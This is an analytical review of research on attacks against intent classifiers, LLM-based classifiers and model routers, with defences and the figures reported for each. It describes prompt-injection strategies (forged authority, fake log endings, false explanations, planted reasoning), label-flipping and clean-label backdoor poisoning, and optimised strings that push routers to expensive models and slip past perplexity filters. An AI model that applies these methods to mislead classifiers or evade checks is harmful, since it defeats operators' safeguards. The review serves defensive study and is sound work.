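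Sengupta and colleagues, at Amazon, studied everyday variation rather than attacks. They trained a BERT model to label intents and slots together and tested it on ATIS, the flight queries, and on SNIPS, a set of requests such as playing a song. Trained staff rewrote requests with synonyms, abbreviations and paraphrases, while programs added misspellings and capital letters. They report F1 for slots, a score out of 100 that falls when the model misses a value or marks one wrongly.

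| Change to the request | Intent accuracy, ATIS | Intent accuracy, SNIPS | Slot F1, ATIS | Slot F1, SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 98.3% | 94.5 | 97.0 |
| Misspellings | 97.4% | 98.7% | 86.5 | 91.2 |
| Abbreviations | 85.5% | 97.6% | 78.0 | 88.1 |
| Paraphrase | 77.8% | 98.5% | 89.8 | 94.9 |
| Synonyms | 76.8% | 98.5% | 91.0 | 96.3 |
| All capitals | 72.2% | 23.3% | 22.7 | 5.0 |

Across both collections and all the types of variation, intent accuracy fell by an average of 13.5% and slot F1 by 18.9 points. On SNIPS, nearly all the loss in intent accuracy came from words in capital letters, which BERT split into fragments it could not connect with the words' usual forms. Synonyms and paraphrases caused large losses only on ATIS, where the training requests used about half as many different words outside the slot values as those in SNIPS. A retailer whose training messages are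 all worded alike can expect results closer to those on ATIS.

Misspellings barely affected intent classification but lowered slot F1 on ATIS by 8 points. Punctuation had a similar effect, as the model sometimes included the full stop after "Pittsburgh" in the city's name. A test that measures only intent accuracy will miss these slot errors.

Training on a mixture of all the variations recovered an average of 10.8 points of intent accuracy and 15 points of slot F1, with little effect on clean requests. Most of the recovery came from capitals, where accuracy on SNIPS rose from 23.3% to 98.6%. This is much better than Facebook's result, but the problem was also easier, because developers can list common kinds of noise in advance and train on them. An attacker can look for whatever the training left out.

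Two newer papers add a little evidence. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* reports that training a small model to focus on the words that separate similar intents makes it more robust on three datasets. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* used a language model to disguise maths problems as coding tasks. The added coding vocabulary made trained classifiers more likely to label the problems as coding, and even GPT-5, a general language model, recognised only 64% of those disguised as bug reports.

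There is therefore still little evidence on deliberate attacks against intent-and-slot models. The two most detailed studies, from 2019 and 2021, did not test attacks aimed at a particular intent. They also did not measure how often an attacker could put a chosen value in a slot, which matters most when the slot holds an address or a payee.

### What a robustness certificate covers

Adversarial training protects against the attacks that developers included and others like them. Certified robustness aims higher, at a mathematical guarantee that no change of a specified kind can alter the label. For word substitution, the specification is a list of permitted replacements for each word. If $S(x)$ is the set of all texts that someone can make from $x$ with these replacements, the classifier $f$ is robust at $x$ when

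$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x).$$

Testing every version is impossible. A message of 20 words with eight permitted replacements each has $9^{20}$ versions, or about 12 billion billion. Certification methods instead calculate how far the model's outputs could move. Bouri and Saoud use the bound

$$|F_i(x') - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|.$$

Here $F_i$ is one of the outputs, $\delta_j$ is the change in the $j$th number that represents the text, and $M_{ij}$ is the most that output $i$ can change per unit of change in that number. In the earlier example, with scores of 0.52 and 0.48, a proof that neither score can move by more than 0.01 would show that the label stays the same, because the scores could get no closer than 0.51 and 0.49. Bouri and Saoud train the model to keep the values of $M$ small, which makes it less sensitive to substitutions.

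They compared this method, called GBM, with other defences on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions on ten topics. The figures below are for a convolutional network, a small model that detects short patterns of words, under a 2019 attack that replaces words with synonyms.

| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary text | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 6.8% |
| Adversarial training (ATFL) | 72.5% | 62.5% |
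| Certified training (interval bounds) | 63.1% | 54.9% |
| Certified training (GBM) | 72.8% | 66.2% |

Interval bounds, an older certification method, lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 9.5 points in this test and by about 20 points on a BiLSTM. GBM avoided that loss in this test, and adversarial training came close to GBM but provided no certificate. On film reviews, a BERT model with no defence scored 10.3% under TextFooler, an attack from 2020, while one trained with GBM scored 90.6% and lost no accuracy on ordinary text.

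Bouri and Saoud describe 84.3% on film reviews as certified robust accuracy, but it is the share of reviews that the model labelled correctly under one attack program. The result shows resistance to that program. Certification would require showing that no permitted substitution could change the label.

A successor called S-GBT also limits how quickly the model's sensitivity changes, but it appears to do worse than GBM under the same attack on Yahoo! Answers. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, report 88.6% accuracy, more than 20 points above GBM's 66.2%, but they count only questions that the model answered correctly before the attack. The model's ordinary accuracy had dropped to 63.3%, so it answered about 56% of all questions correctly under attack. Bouri and Saoud drew GBM's test questions at random, so its 66.2% already takes ordinary errors into account.

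Even a true certificate would protect the retailer only against the replacements on the developer's list, and attackers can use others. Both GBM and S-GBT assume that the text keeps the same number of words, so they do not cover deletions or the kind of added text that changed GLiNER2.5's output. Bouri and Saoud also state that GBM does not apply directly to labelling individual words, which is how many models find slot values. A certificate could therefore protect "change delivery address" against a list of synonyms but not protect the address itself.

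### Mislabelled training examples

Label-flipping poisoning moves the classifier's decision boundary, but the attacker needs influence over the training labels. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) gives the example of a malicious annotator. Customers have the same influence if the retailer retrains on their corrections. A customer could repeatedly change the label on address-change requests to "order status".

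The number of bad labels needed depends heavily on the attacker's aim. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested general damage by flipping 5% to 20% of the labels in two collections of small images. On handwritten digits with 20% of labels flipped, logistic regression, a simple classifier, lost 7 percentage points of accuracy, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost less than 1. An attacker who wants to ruin a classifier this way needs many bad labels, and the developer may well notice the damage.

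Damaging a single label can take far fewer altered examples. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the training data, made the model mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the data, so the 48 relabelled trucks were roughly one in six.

Overall accuracy can hide this attack for a simple reason. If a class makes up a share $\beta$ of the test examples, getting every one of them wrong lowers accuracy by at most $\beta$:

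$$\Delta \mathrm{Acc} \le \beta.$$

If address changes are 3% of the retailer's messages, the classifier could misclassify all of them and lose only 3 percentage points of overall accuracy. The rarer an intent is, the less its errors lower overall accuracy, even if those errors do the most harm. Measuring accuracy separately for each intent would expose the problem if the test labels come from trusted staff and not from the same customer feedback.

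Both experiments used sounds or images, so their percentages may not hold for intent classifiers. The evidence on text comes largely from spam filters. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) cites work in which relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate significantly reduced detection. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) describes an attack on the SpamBayes filter that used spam padded with ordinary words. Training on such spam can make a filter mark legitimate email as spam. The survey calls the attacks mostly hypothetical and questions whether they would work on other text tasks.

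*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) recounts that in 2011 Biggio and colleagues damaged classifiers by flipping carefully chosen labels, even though the classifiers' training was meant to withstand errors. Several defences followed, some with theoretical guarantees. But removing every false label would not stop all poisoning. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) reports attacks on BERT classifiers that succeeded more than 99.5% of the time using correctly labelled training examples. These attacks plant a hidden signal in the wording of the examples, and the model gives the attacker's label when the signal appears in a later message. Because the training labels are correct, a retailer whose staff checked every customer correction would find nothing wrong with them.

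## Experiments on general language models prompted to classify

A retailer that prompts a general language model faces the risk of prompt injection instead of poisoned corrections from customers. Developers often limit the answer to a list of labels to contain this risk. The limit stops an attacker from getting a poem or a password, but not from getting a different label. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* that filters on the answer do not help here, because the attacker's label is an allowed answer.

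### Hostile text in security logs

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested output limits and other defences on security logs, which contain some text written by intruders. They asked gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, to label a log, summarise it, or recommend a response. Each test condition used 200 artificial logs, 120 of attacks and 80 of normal activity. A program added hostile text to one field of every attack log, such as the web address the intruder had requested.

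The hostile text followed one of four strategies:

- A direct override tells the model to disregard its instructions.
- Forged authority is a claim to speak for the security team.
- Fake structure imitates the end of the log, followed by an official verdict.
- A disguised instruction looks like encoded data.

Pandey and Bhujang compared a bare prompt with three defences. Structured prompting puts tags around each field and tells the model that the contents are untrusted data. Input cleaning adds to this a program that replaces suspicious phrases before the model reads them. Constrained output uses structured prompting without cleaning and limits the answer to "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious". The table shows how often the model labelled a malicious log benign.

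| Strategy | Bare prompt | Structured prompting | Input cleaning | Constrained output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Forged authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Fake structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Disguised instruction | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Limiting the output left more than twice as many successful forged-authority attacks as structured prompting alone. Pandey and Bhujang explain that cleaning the input weakens the forged claim before the model reads it, while an output limit takes effect too late to do so. The claim changes how the model weighs the evidence, and they think having few answers to choose from then leads the model to answer "benign" more often.

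This accounts for the gap between constrained output and cleaning, but not for the larger gap between constrained output and structured prompting, which also leaves the claim in place. They also call the choice binary, although their method lists three labels. Perhaps restricting the output turned hedged answers into "benign", but they did not test this. They put the margin of error at 7 to 9 percentage points, so the difference between 15% and 22% may be due to chance, but the difference between 15% and 33% is too large for that.

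Averaged over all strategies and tasks, constrained output was the best defence. Attacks succeeded 11.8% of the time against it, compared with 13.2% for cleaning, 17.3% for structured prompting and 26.6% for the bare prompt. But its lead came from summaries and recommendations. On labels alone, structured prompting did best, at 8%, followed by cleaning at 11% and constrained output at 12%. A developer who used the overall average to choose a defence for a classifier would therefore pick the worst of the three for that task.

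The comparison between tasks is more favourable to the classifier-only role. With the bare prompt, fake structure made the model omit or play down the attack in 96% of summaries but mislabel only 17% of logs. A summary can mislead in many ways without stating anything false. Forged authority worked more often on labels (68%) than on summaries (49%), so asking for a label is not safer against every attack.

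Direct override had a 0% success rate, but Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst, which was based on earlier research, predicted 92% with the bare prompt. The difference shows how quickly such results go out of date. Plain instructions have also failed against trained routers, as the next section describes. But a test limited to plain instructions would have missed both strategies that worked here.

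### Phishing emails

Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, asked three models to label emails as phishing or safe. They added one direct override to 1,000 phishing emails. They also had GPT-4o rewrite 189 phishing emails in professional business language, without adding any instruction to the classifier. They then added six kinds of injection to the rewritten emails, for a total of 1,134 tests.

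| Model | Missed after direct override | Missed after rewording | Missed after rewording and injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.3% | 12.7% | 2.9% |
| Grok-3 | 12.3% | 0% | 1.6% |

The most resistant model depends on the attack. Claude Sonnet 4 missed the fewest phishing emails after a direct override and the most after rewording, while Grok-3 did the reverse. Adding an injection to the reworded emails seems to have made them easier for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o to catch. Honest emails rarely contain instructions to a classifier, so the models may have treated the injection as a sign of phishing. The retailer can't count on this effect, because its labels describe what a customer wants, not whether the message is honest.

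Some of Grok-3's 12.3% may be ordinary mistakes, because Hasan and colleagues attacked all 1,000 phishing emails, including any that the model would have missed anyway. They also cite attack success rates of 10–40% in their conclusion, but their results for injection and rewording range from 0% to 12.7%. Only false alarms on translated emails reached the higher figures.

### Phishing websites

Attacks succeed more often on websites, where an attacker can hide text from visitors in page titles, code comments or invisible elements. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) built fake login pages for ten well-known brands and placed each of 25 injected messages in eight positions, producing 2,000 pages. Each model received the page's code, a screenshot and the web address, and had to return a record with a true-or-false field for whether the site was phishing. Before the attack,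 every model identified every page correctly in all five trials.

| Model | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt | Full defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% |

The figures are attack success rates. The detailed prompt, which explained how to inspect a page for phishing, helped GPT-5 considerably but made Grok 4 Fast worse. The full defence marked the page's contents as untrusted, using boundary markers an attacker could not predict. It also gave the model a list of each brand's genuine domains and checked the format of its answer. With this defence, GPT-5 wrongly flagged only 1.2% of 250 ordinary websites, but Gemma 3 wrongly flagged 25.2%, up from 6.5% with the simple prompt. Part of Gemma 3's improvement may therefore have come from calling more sites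 phishing.

The most successful technique was a false explanation, such as a claim that the page belonged to a security training exercise. It succeeded in 58.3% of attempts against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast with the simple prompt. A false explanation can change the label without giving the model a new task, because it makes a claim that would justify a different label if it were true. A model that sees only the page may be unable to check that claim.

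Attacks also worked on narrower tasks. In a smaller test with 40 pages, Koide and colleagues asked the models only whether a page requested login details, a yes-or-no question. Attacks succeeded in 20% of cases against GPT-5 and 25% against Llama 4. When the task was to extract the brand's name, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded in 12.5% of cases, and the model sometimes returned an invented organisation that appeared only in the injected text. For the retailer, this would mean that an attacker had supplied a slot value.

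The attacks also worked when the researchers added injections to 25 real phishing sites. GPT-5 failed 52.0% of the time on these sites with the simple prompt and 8.9% with the full defence, both higher rates than on the artificial pages. The researchers also looked for phishing sites that already contained such injections and found no clear examples, although others have seen attempts outside the laboratory, which a later section covers.

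### Wrong answers and malformed answers

GPT-5 failed in a different way in one case, when a role-playing instruction made it put a dog's bark in the field that should have held "true" or "false". GPT-5 still correctly described the page as phishing in its written explanation, but the program could not use its answer.

A wrong answer is harder for code to detect than a malformed one. If the model returns "false" for a phishing page, the answer passes a format check because it has the right field and type of value. A malformed answer fails the check, and the program must then act without a verdict. If the program blocks pages only when the model returns "true", it will let the phishing page through. If it holds the page for a person to review, it will catch it, but an attacker can fill the queue with such pages. Code that does not check the format may crash. In some programming languages any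 non-empty text counts as true, so careless code could even have read the bark as the correct verdict.

The two failures also need different remedies, because structured output can prevent the bark but not a wrong "false". A phisher may profit from either failure, but someone trying to redirect one of the retailer's parcels needs a valid record with a particular intent and address, because a malformed answer would only stop the retailer from handling the message.

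### Renaming the labels

An injection that asks for a label has to identify it, so one possible defense is to hide the labels' names. Li and Shan (2025), in *Semantics as a Shield*, call this Label Disguise Defense. The classifier learns from a few examples to replace "positive" and "negative" with other words, such as "good" and "bad" or "cat" and "dog", and code converts its answer back. An injection that asks for "negative" then does not name a valid answer.

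Li and Shan tested eight pairs of substitute labels on 200 film reviews with nine model configurations. Every review contained the same kind of injected request, which asked for the wrong label by its original name. They compared the results with those of a classifier that was given similar examples but used the ordinary labels. In seven of the nine configurations, at least one pair raised accuracy under attack. The largest gain was 13.4 percentage points, for Llama 3.2 with "green" and "red" as the labels.

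That result is weaker than it appears, because Li and Shan identified the best pair for each model after seeing the results, while a developer has to choose before an attack. The four pairs with some link to sentiment, such as "happy" and "sad", beat the ordinary labels on average in only three configurations, and the other four pairs did so in none. A bad choice could also greatly reduce accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy under attack fell from 49.4% with ordinary labels to 1.9% when the labels were strings of punctuation.

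It is also unclear how much of any gain came from resisting the attack. Let $C$ be accuracy on reviews with no injection and $L$ the accuracy lost to the attack, so that accuracy under attack is $A = C - L$. The effect of changing labels is then

$$A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}} = (C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{old}}) + (L_{\text{old}} - L_{\text{new}}).$$

Accuracy can rise because the attack does less damage or because the new labels make the task easier. Li and Shan have no results for the same prompts without an attack, so they cannot separate the two effects. They also acknowledge that the original code and logs are unavailable, that they used a single attack template, and that no attacker in the test knew the substitute names. An attacker who didn't know the names could still describe the label they wanted, and a capable model might translate that description into the substitute name.

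### Attacks that give no command

Disguised labels offer no obvious protection against text that contains no instruction to choose a label. In *Reasoning Hijacking*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) added text that gave false rules for deciding whether something was spam, toxic or a negative review, then applied those rules to the input to reach the wrong conclusion. The text included no instruction to choose the corresponding label or abandon the task.

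Liu and colleagues' attack, which combined false rules with made-up reasoning, changed 94–96% of Gemma 3 27B's correct labels. The false rules alone changed 46–58%, so the reasoning accounted for much of the effect. Prompts that warned the model about injected instructions left the attack's success rate almost unchanged, whereas on film reviews the same kind of warning cut the success rate of one conventional injection from 100% to 1.6%. Against two defences that train models to ignore commands in untrusted text, the attack still succeeded in 15–59% of cases, depending on the task and the defence.

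Checking the output format would have caught few of these attacks, because the model still did its assigned task but used the attacker's rules. When Liu and colleagues asked Gemma for a set format, 98% of its answers under this attack followed it, compared with at most 49% under the conventional injections.

A similar attack adds text that imitates a human annotator's objection to a moderation decision. According to *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026), the strongest version reduced GPT-5.1's accuracy by 24.5% and Gemini 2.5's by 48.5%, relative to their original levels. Most of the models were easier to mislead into calling harmless posts hateful than into calling hateful posts harmless. An attacker could use the first error against someone else's post.

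### Rewording the message

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, compared rewording, which adds neither a command nor an argument, with conventional injection on the same tasks. Language models rewrote each text for up to eight further rounds, using the label the target model gave as feedback, and another model checked that the result was still similar to the original.

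| Task | GPT-4o, injection | GPT-4o, rewording | Llama-3-70B, injection | Llama-3-70B, rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 0% | 51.5% | 38.1% | 63.5% |
| Hate speech | 2.2% | 96.8% | 100% | 98.9% |
| Toxic comments | 0% | 75.0% | 44.0% | 86.0% |
| Fake news | 5.8% | 65.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Spam, second collection | 0.7% | 47.4% | 67.3% | 61.3% |

Sultana and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's resistance to injection to OpenAI's training it to prioritize a developer's instructions over commands in the input. That training does not help when the input contains no command. A simple language-model detector caught every injection but missed 92–100% of the reworded texts. A retailer that tests only for injection could therefore wrongly conclude that GPT-4o is nearly immune to manipulation.

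These rates somewhat overstate the problem, because the rewriting sometimes changed the meaning. Sultana and colleagues found that some hateful texts had become less aggressive and that rewritten spam often lacked the original links and phone numbers. Some of the new labels may therefore be correct, as with BeamAttack.

The success of an attack also depends on the attacker's effort. Simple automatic edits and paraphrases changed at most 1.2% of labels on either model. In the email experiment, Hasan and colleagues rewrote each message without feedback from the classifier, and the models missed at most 12.7% of the rewritten messages. An attacker who can see the label and try again succeeds much more often. Many customers can do this, because the assistant's reply shows which intent it chose.

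Changing only a few words can still manipulate smaller models. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) replaced at most five words in each text. After each substitution, they prompted the model to state its confidence, and they kept the changes that lowered it. Across three tasks, this succeeded in 20–46% of cases against Llama-3-8B and 18–39% against Mistral-7B. But *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that such small edits barely affect JEV, the decision model that was hardest to manipulate in the earlier experiment with added text.

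### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

The researchers measured different things, so comparing these percentages cannot establish whether websites are more dangerous than emails, or whether rewording is more dangerous than injection.

| Study | Inputs that count | What counts as a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang, labels only | All malicious logs | The model answers "benign" |
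| Hasan and colleagues | Phishing emails for which the model gave a readable answer | The model answers "safe" |
| Koide and colleagues | All phishing pages | Any answer except "true", including refusals and malformed answers |
| Liu and colleagues | Inputs labelled correctly before the attack | Any wrong label |
| Sultana and colleagues | Texts labelled correctly before the attack | A wrong label for a rewording that the checker accepts |

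Suppose a model under attack receives 100 phishing pages. It calls 70 of them phishing and 10 safe, and gives unusable answers for the other 20. The rule used for websites counts the unusable answers as successful attacks, so the attack success rate is 30%. The rule used for emails excludes them, so the same answers give a rate of 10 in 80, or 12.5%.

The defender's prompt can matter even more. GPT-5's failure rate on the same 2,000 pages ranged from 0.3% to 39.9%, depending on the defence. The number of labels also affects the result. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than comparisons between experiments. One example is the comparison of GPT-4o's results for injection and rewording on the same task, although the two attackers had different amounts of feedback.

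### Results on models released in 2026

The problem persists in newer models. In November 2026, Yao and colleagues tested three general language models and two decision models on sorting news articles into four topics. They added a forged note stating that someone had verified the article's category. A stronger version also claimed that the label was certain. The rates below are for 300 articles, excluding any that the model had already given the attacker's label.

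| Model | Forged note | Note claiming certainty | Note claiming certainty, with rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 63% | 100% | 33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31% | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 28% | 100% | 2% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 1% | 76% | 0% |
| JEV 1.14 | 10% | 15% | 3% |

Under the rules, the model had to treat everything between two markers as data and follow no instructions found there. The placement of the rules made a large difference. Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash received them in the system message, the part of a request reserved for the developer's instructions, while gpt-6-luna received them after the question. When Yao and colleagues moved the same rules into gpt-6-luna's system message, the rate fell from 33% to 3%. Text that imitated the closing marker succeeded 89% of the time with the rules after the question and 4% with them in the system message. A brief warning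 without markers had little effect on the stronger note in any of the three general models.

Flagging uncertain answers for human review would miss many of these attacks. Yao and colleagues set the flag to trigger on about 5% of ordinary articles. On the three general models, it missed 36–73% of the successful attacks with the plain note and 95–100% of those with the claim of certainty, which made the models report high confidence in the attacker's label. Checking the answer with a second general model also failed, because the second model chose the same wrong label in 99–100% of cases. JEV chose the wrong label in only 10–12%, so a very different kind of model can be a better check.

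Birur and colleagues found much the same on gpt-6-luna. Their attacks produced the intended wrong answer in 84–92% of attempts, whether the model's original decision had been close or confident. On JEV, the success rate fell from 62% for the closest decisions to 21% for the most confident. Across the models, even failed attacks lowered confidence enough to trigger human review in 66–91% of the confident decisions they targeted, so an attacker who can't change the label can still overload the reviewers.

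The low rates with rules in the system message are the most encouraging result for developers, but they come from one news-sorting task and a few attack texts that Yao and colleagues wrote by hand. Attackers who search for better wording may succeed more often. Yao and colleagues also did not test the rules against rewording.

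## Experiments on routers that choose a model or an agent

A router that chooses between models also picks from a fixed list, often of only two, but its choice affects the quality and cost of the answer. Suppose the retailer uses a cheap model for simple questions and a better, more expensive one for complicated complaints. A customer who gets the router to label every message "difficult" always receives the better model at the retailer's expense. This counts as an attack because the retailer did not mean to provide that model for simple questions.

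### How a cost-saving router decides

A typical cost-saving router gives each query a score for how much it needs the expensive model, then compares the score with a threshold. If $S(q)$ is the score of query $q$ and $\tau$ is the threshold, the rule is

$$R(q) = \begin{cases} \text{cheap model} & \text{if } S(q) < \tau \\ \text{expensive model} & \text{if } S(q) \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.6, a question about opening hours that scores 0.2 goes to the cheap model, and a long complaint that scores 0.8 goes to the expensive one.

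The operator sets the threshold by scoring a sample of ordinary queries. Setting it at the median score sends half of the sample to each model, but that share can change if later queries differ from the sample. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) found that a threshold set on general chat questions sent about 98% of exam questions and maths problems to the expensive model, with no attacker involved.

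### Text that makes any query look difficult

Shafran and colleagues attacked four open-source routers that had learned from people's judgements of which model answered better. They used 72 open-ended questions from the MT-Bench benchmark, 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 100 school maths problems from GSM8K. For each benchmark, they set the thresholds to send about half of the queries to the expensive model. They then used a program to optimise a short, meaningless string against the router, and put the same string in front of every query.

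The table shows the share of queries that went to the expensive model before and after the attack, averaged over ten strings for each router.

| How the router scores a query | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to past queries | 81% → 100% | 43% → 94% | 52% → 99% |
| Matrix factorisation, which matches learned numbers for the query and each model | 58% → 100% | 53% → 90% | 54% → 100% |
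| BERT, trained as a classifier | 67% → 100% | 47% → 100% | 56% → 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, trained to rate difficulty | 57% → 88% | 53% → 98% | 53% → 97% |

The attack raised the share of queries that the routers sent to the expensive model from 43–81% to 88–100%. Even in the weakest case, the string moved 73% of the queries that would otherwise have gone to the cheap model. It never moved a query the other way, so an attacker could add it to every query without checking which ones needed it.

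The operator pays more on both the maths problems and the multiple-choice questions, but the customer's gain depends on the difference in accuracy between the two models. On the maths problems, where the stronger model had a large lead, the share of correct answers rose from 44–50% to 63–67%. On the multiple-choice questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 66% and 64%, so the attack improved the results little.

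These attackers knew how the router worked. Shafran and colleagues also tested attackers who did not and instead reused strings optimised against a different router. On average, they moved 70% of the queries that would have gone to the cheap model, compared with 94% for attackers who knew the router. The share depended on the pair of routers, ranging from 16% to 82% on the multiple-choice questions. Keeping a router secret therefore gives some protection, but an operator can't tell in advance how much.

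### Why plain instructions mostly failed

Telling the router that a query is difficult usually did not achieve the same result. Shafran and colleagues tried four such instructions with each router on each benchmark, 48 combinations in all. In seven combinations, the instruction moved at least 98% of the queries that would otherwise have gone to the cheaper model. In 40, it moved 55% or fewer.

Four of the seven successes were on the similarity router, where all four instructions worked with the open-ended questions. The other three were on the BERT router, where one instruction worked with every benchmark. On the matrix-factorisation router, no instruction moved any queries to the expensive model, and with the maths problems, all four sent every query meant for the expensive model to the cheap one.

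As with GLiNER2.5, the added words only shift a trained classifier's scores, and not necessarily in the direction their meaning suggests. The Llama router is itself a language model, but training it to rate difficulty seems to have left it with little tendency to follow instructions, since they rerouted at most 55% of the queries it would otherwise have sent to the cheaper model.

Even unoptimised random strings moved between 6% and 97% of the queries that would have gone to the cheap model to the expensive one, depending on the router and benchmark. The routers had learned to score ordinary questions, and strange text often raised their scores. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how the Llama router represented queries internally. Its representations of simple queries with attack text in front were close to those of unmodified difficult queries, which need the expensive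 model, and far from those of unmodified simple queries.

Readable text can also have this effect. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write additions based on the features of difficult questions, and these moved 41–90% of the cheap maths queries. They describe the attacker as having no knowledge of the router, but they chose the difficult questions using scores from the same four routers they attacked, so a real outsider might do worse.

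Pushing queries towards the cheap model is usually harder than pushing them towards the expensive one. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, most such attacks moved fewer than 60% of the queries, perhaps because almost any addition makes a query look more complex. The matrix-factorisation router was the exception, and an attack on it cut the system's score on maths problems from 38% to 15%. A customer would have no reason to do this, but someone who can alter other people's queries before they reach the router might. Misrouting can also send a request to a model that is less likely to refuse harmful requests.

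### Commercial routers in late 2024

Shafran and colleagues also tried their strings on commercial routing services in late 2024. They had no access to the services' inner workings, so they reused the 40 strings they had optimised against the open-source routers. They used the 72 open-ended questions as queries.

| Service | Sent to the expensive model before the attack | Share of the other queries moved | Cost after the attack |
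|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | 79–91% | About 1.7 times the original |
| NotDiamond | 82% | 15–21% | Not measured |
| OpenRouter | 4% | None or all, depending on the string | More than 8 times the original when all moved |

Unify and NotDiamond chose between GPT-4o and the cheaper Mixtral 8x7B. OpenRouter chose among three models and sent nearly all queries to the cheapest, Llama-3-70b. Nine of the 40 strings moved all of those queries to GPT-4o, and the other 31 had no effect. Shafran and colleagues could not explain this, because OpenRouter did not document how its router worked. They left out a fourth service, Martian, because it appeared to ignore the list of models they gave it.

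The increases in cost differ so much partly because the services started from different places. Let $p$ be the share of queries that normally go to the expensive model, and let $c_s$ and $c_w$ be the average cost of a query on the expensive and cheap models. If an attacker moves every query to the expensive model, the bill grows by a factor of

$$\frac{c_s}{p\,c_s + (1-p)\,c_w} \le \frac{1}{p}.$$

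The bill could at most roughly double for Unify, where $p = 0.49$, but could in principle have grown 25-fold for OpenRouter, where $p = 0.04$. The potential increase is therefore largest for routers that save a lot of money by rarely using the expensive model.

NotDiamond did better partly because it already sent 82% of queries to the expensive model, which left few for the strings to move. But when Shafran and colleagues changed the expensive model to OpenAI's o1-mini, NotDiamond sent 46% of ordinary queries to the cheap model, and the strings still moved only 13–16% of them. The strings also moved 3–6% of queries from the expensive model to the cheap one.

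These figures describe the services as they were two years ago. The models have changed since, and the routing methods may have too. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 measurements do not update these figures, because they cover the same four open-source routers and no commercial service.

### Filtering out altered queries

Any defence has to be cheap, since checking each query with a powerful model would use up the money that the router saves. Shafran and colleagues therefore tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. They calculated it with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Meaningless strings have high perplexity, and in one test on maths problems the filter caught 97% of the altered queries while wrongly flagging 3% of the unaltered ones.

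They then attacked again with strings optimised both to mislead the router and to look less surprising, as an attacker who knew about the filter might. At the same setting, the filter caught none of the altered queries. The new strings moved 51–100% of cheap queries, compared with 73–100% for the original strings.

RerouteGuard, the filter that Zhang and colleagues propose, looks for the traits of rerouting attacks rather than for odd text in general. It is a small classifier trained on pairs of queries, some of the same kind and some combining an unaltered query with an altered one. It compares each new query with four unaltered examples and blocks the query if it seems to differ from most of them. This takes about 9 milliseconds.

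RerouteGuard detected 99–100% of the altered queries across all the attacks and benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues give its average false-alarm rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. It wrongly flagged about 4% of 11,421 difficult but unaltered questions, which is closer to the higher figure. False alarms on such questions are especially unwelcome because these are the queries for which an operator pays for an expensive model.

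RerouteGuard's near-perfect detection rate was measured on new strings, but these came from the same three types of attack used in its training. Zhang and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, which take RerouteGuard into account. Attackers who could see only the scores from RerouteGuard and the router never succeeded. Those with full knowledge of both succeeded in 26–32% of attempts, compared with 86–99% when there was no defence. RerouteGuard did much better than the perplexity filter, but its designers devised both adaptive attacks, and outsiders may find others.

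Zhang and colleagues had all four routers vote on each query, but attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time, because text that misled one router usually misled the others. Yao and colleagues found much the same when they asked a second general language model to check a label. Classifiers trained on similar data can share a weakness, so their agreement is poor evidence that a label is right.

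### Taking the decision away from the query

An operator can also limit what the router's label can do. Shafran and colleagues suggest watching for customers whose queries go to the expensive model unusually often and giving each customer a separate threshold. An attacker could respond by opening new accounts, which have no history from which to set a threshold.

A spending limit in ordinary code would work regardless of the router's scores. If the limit were 100 expensive answers an hour across all customers, no string could produce a 101st. But an attacker could use up all 100 early and leave honest customers with the cheap model for the rest of the hour. Separate limits for each customer reduce that problem, at least where opening an account takes some effort.

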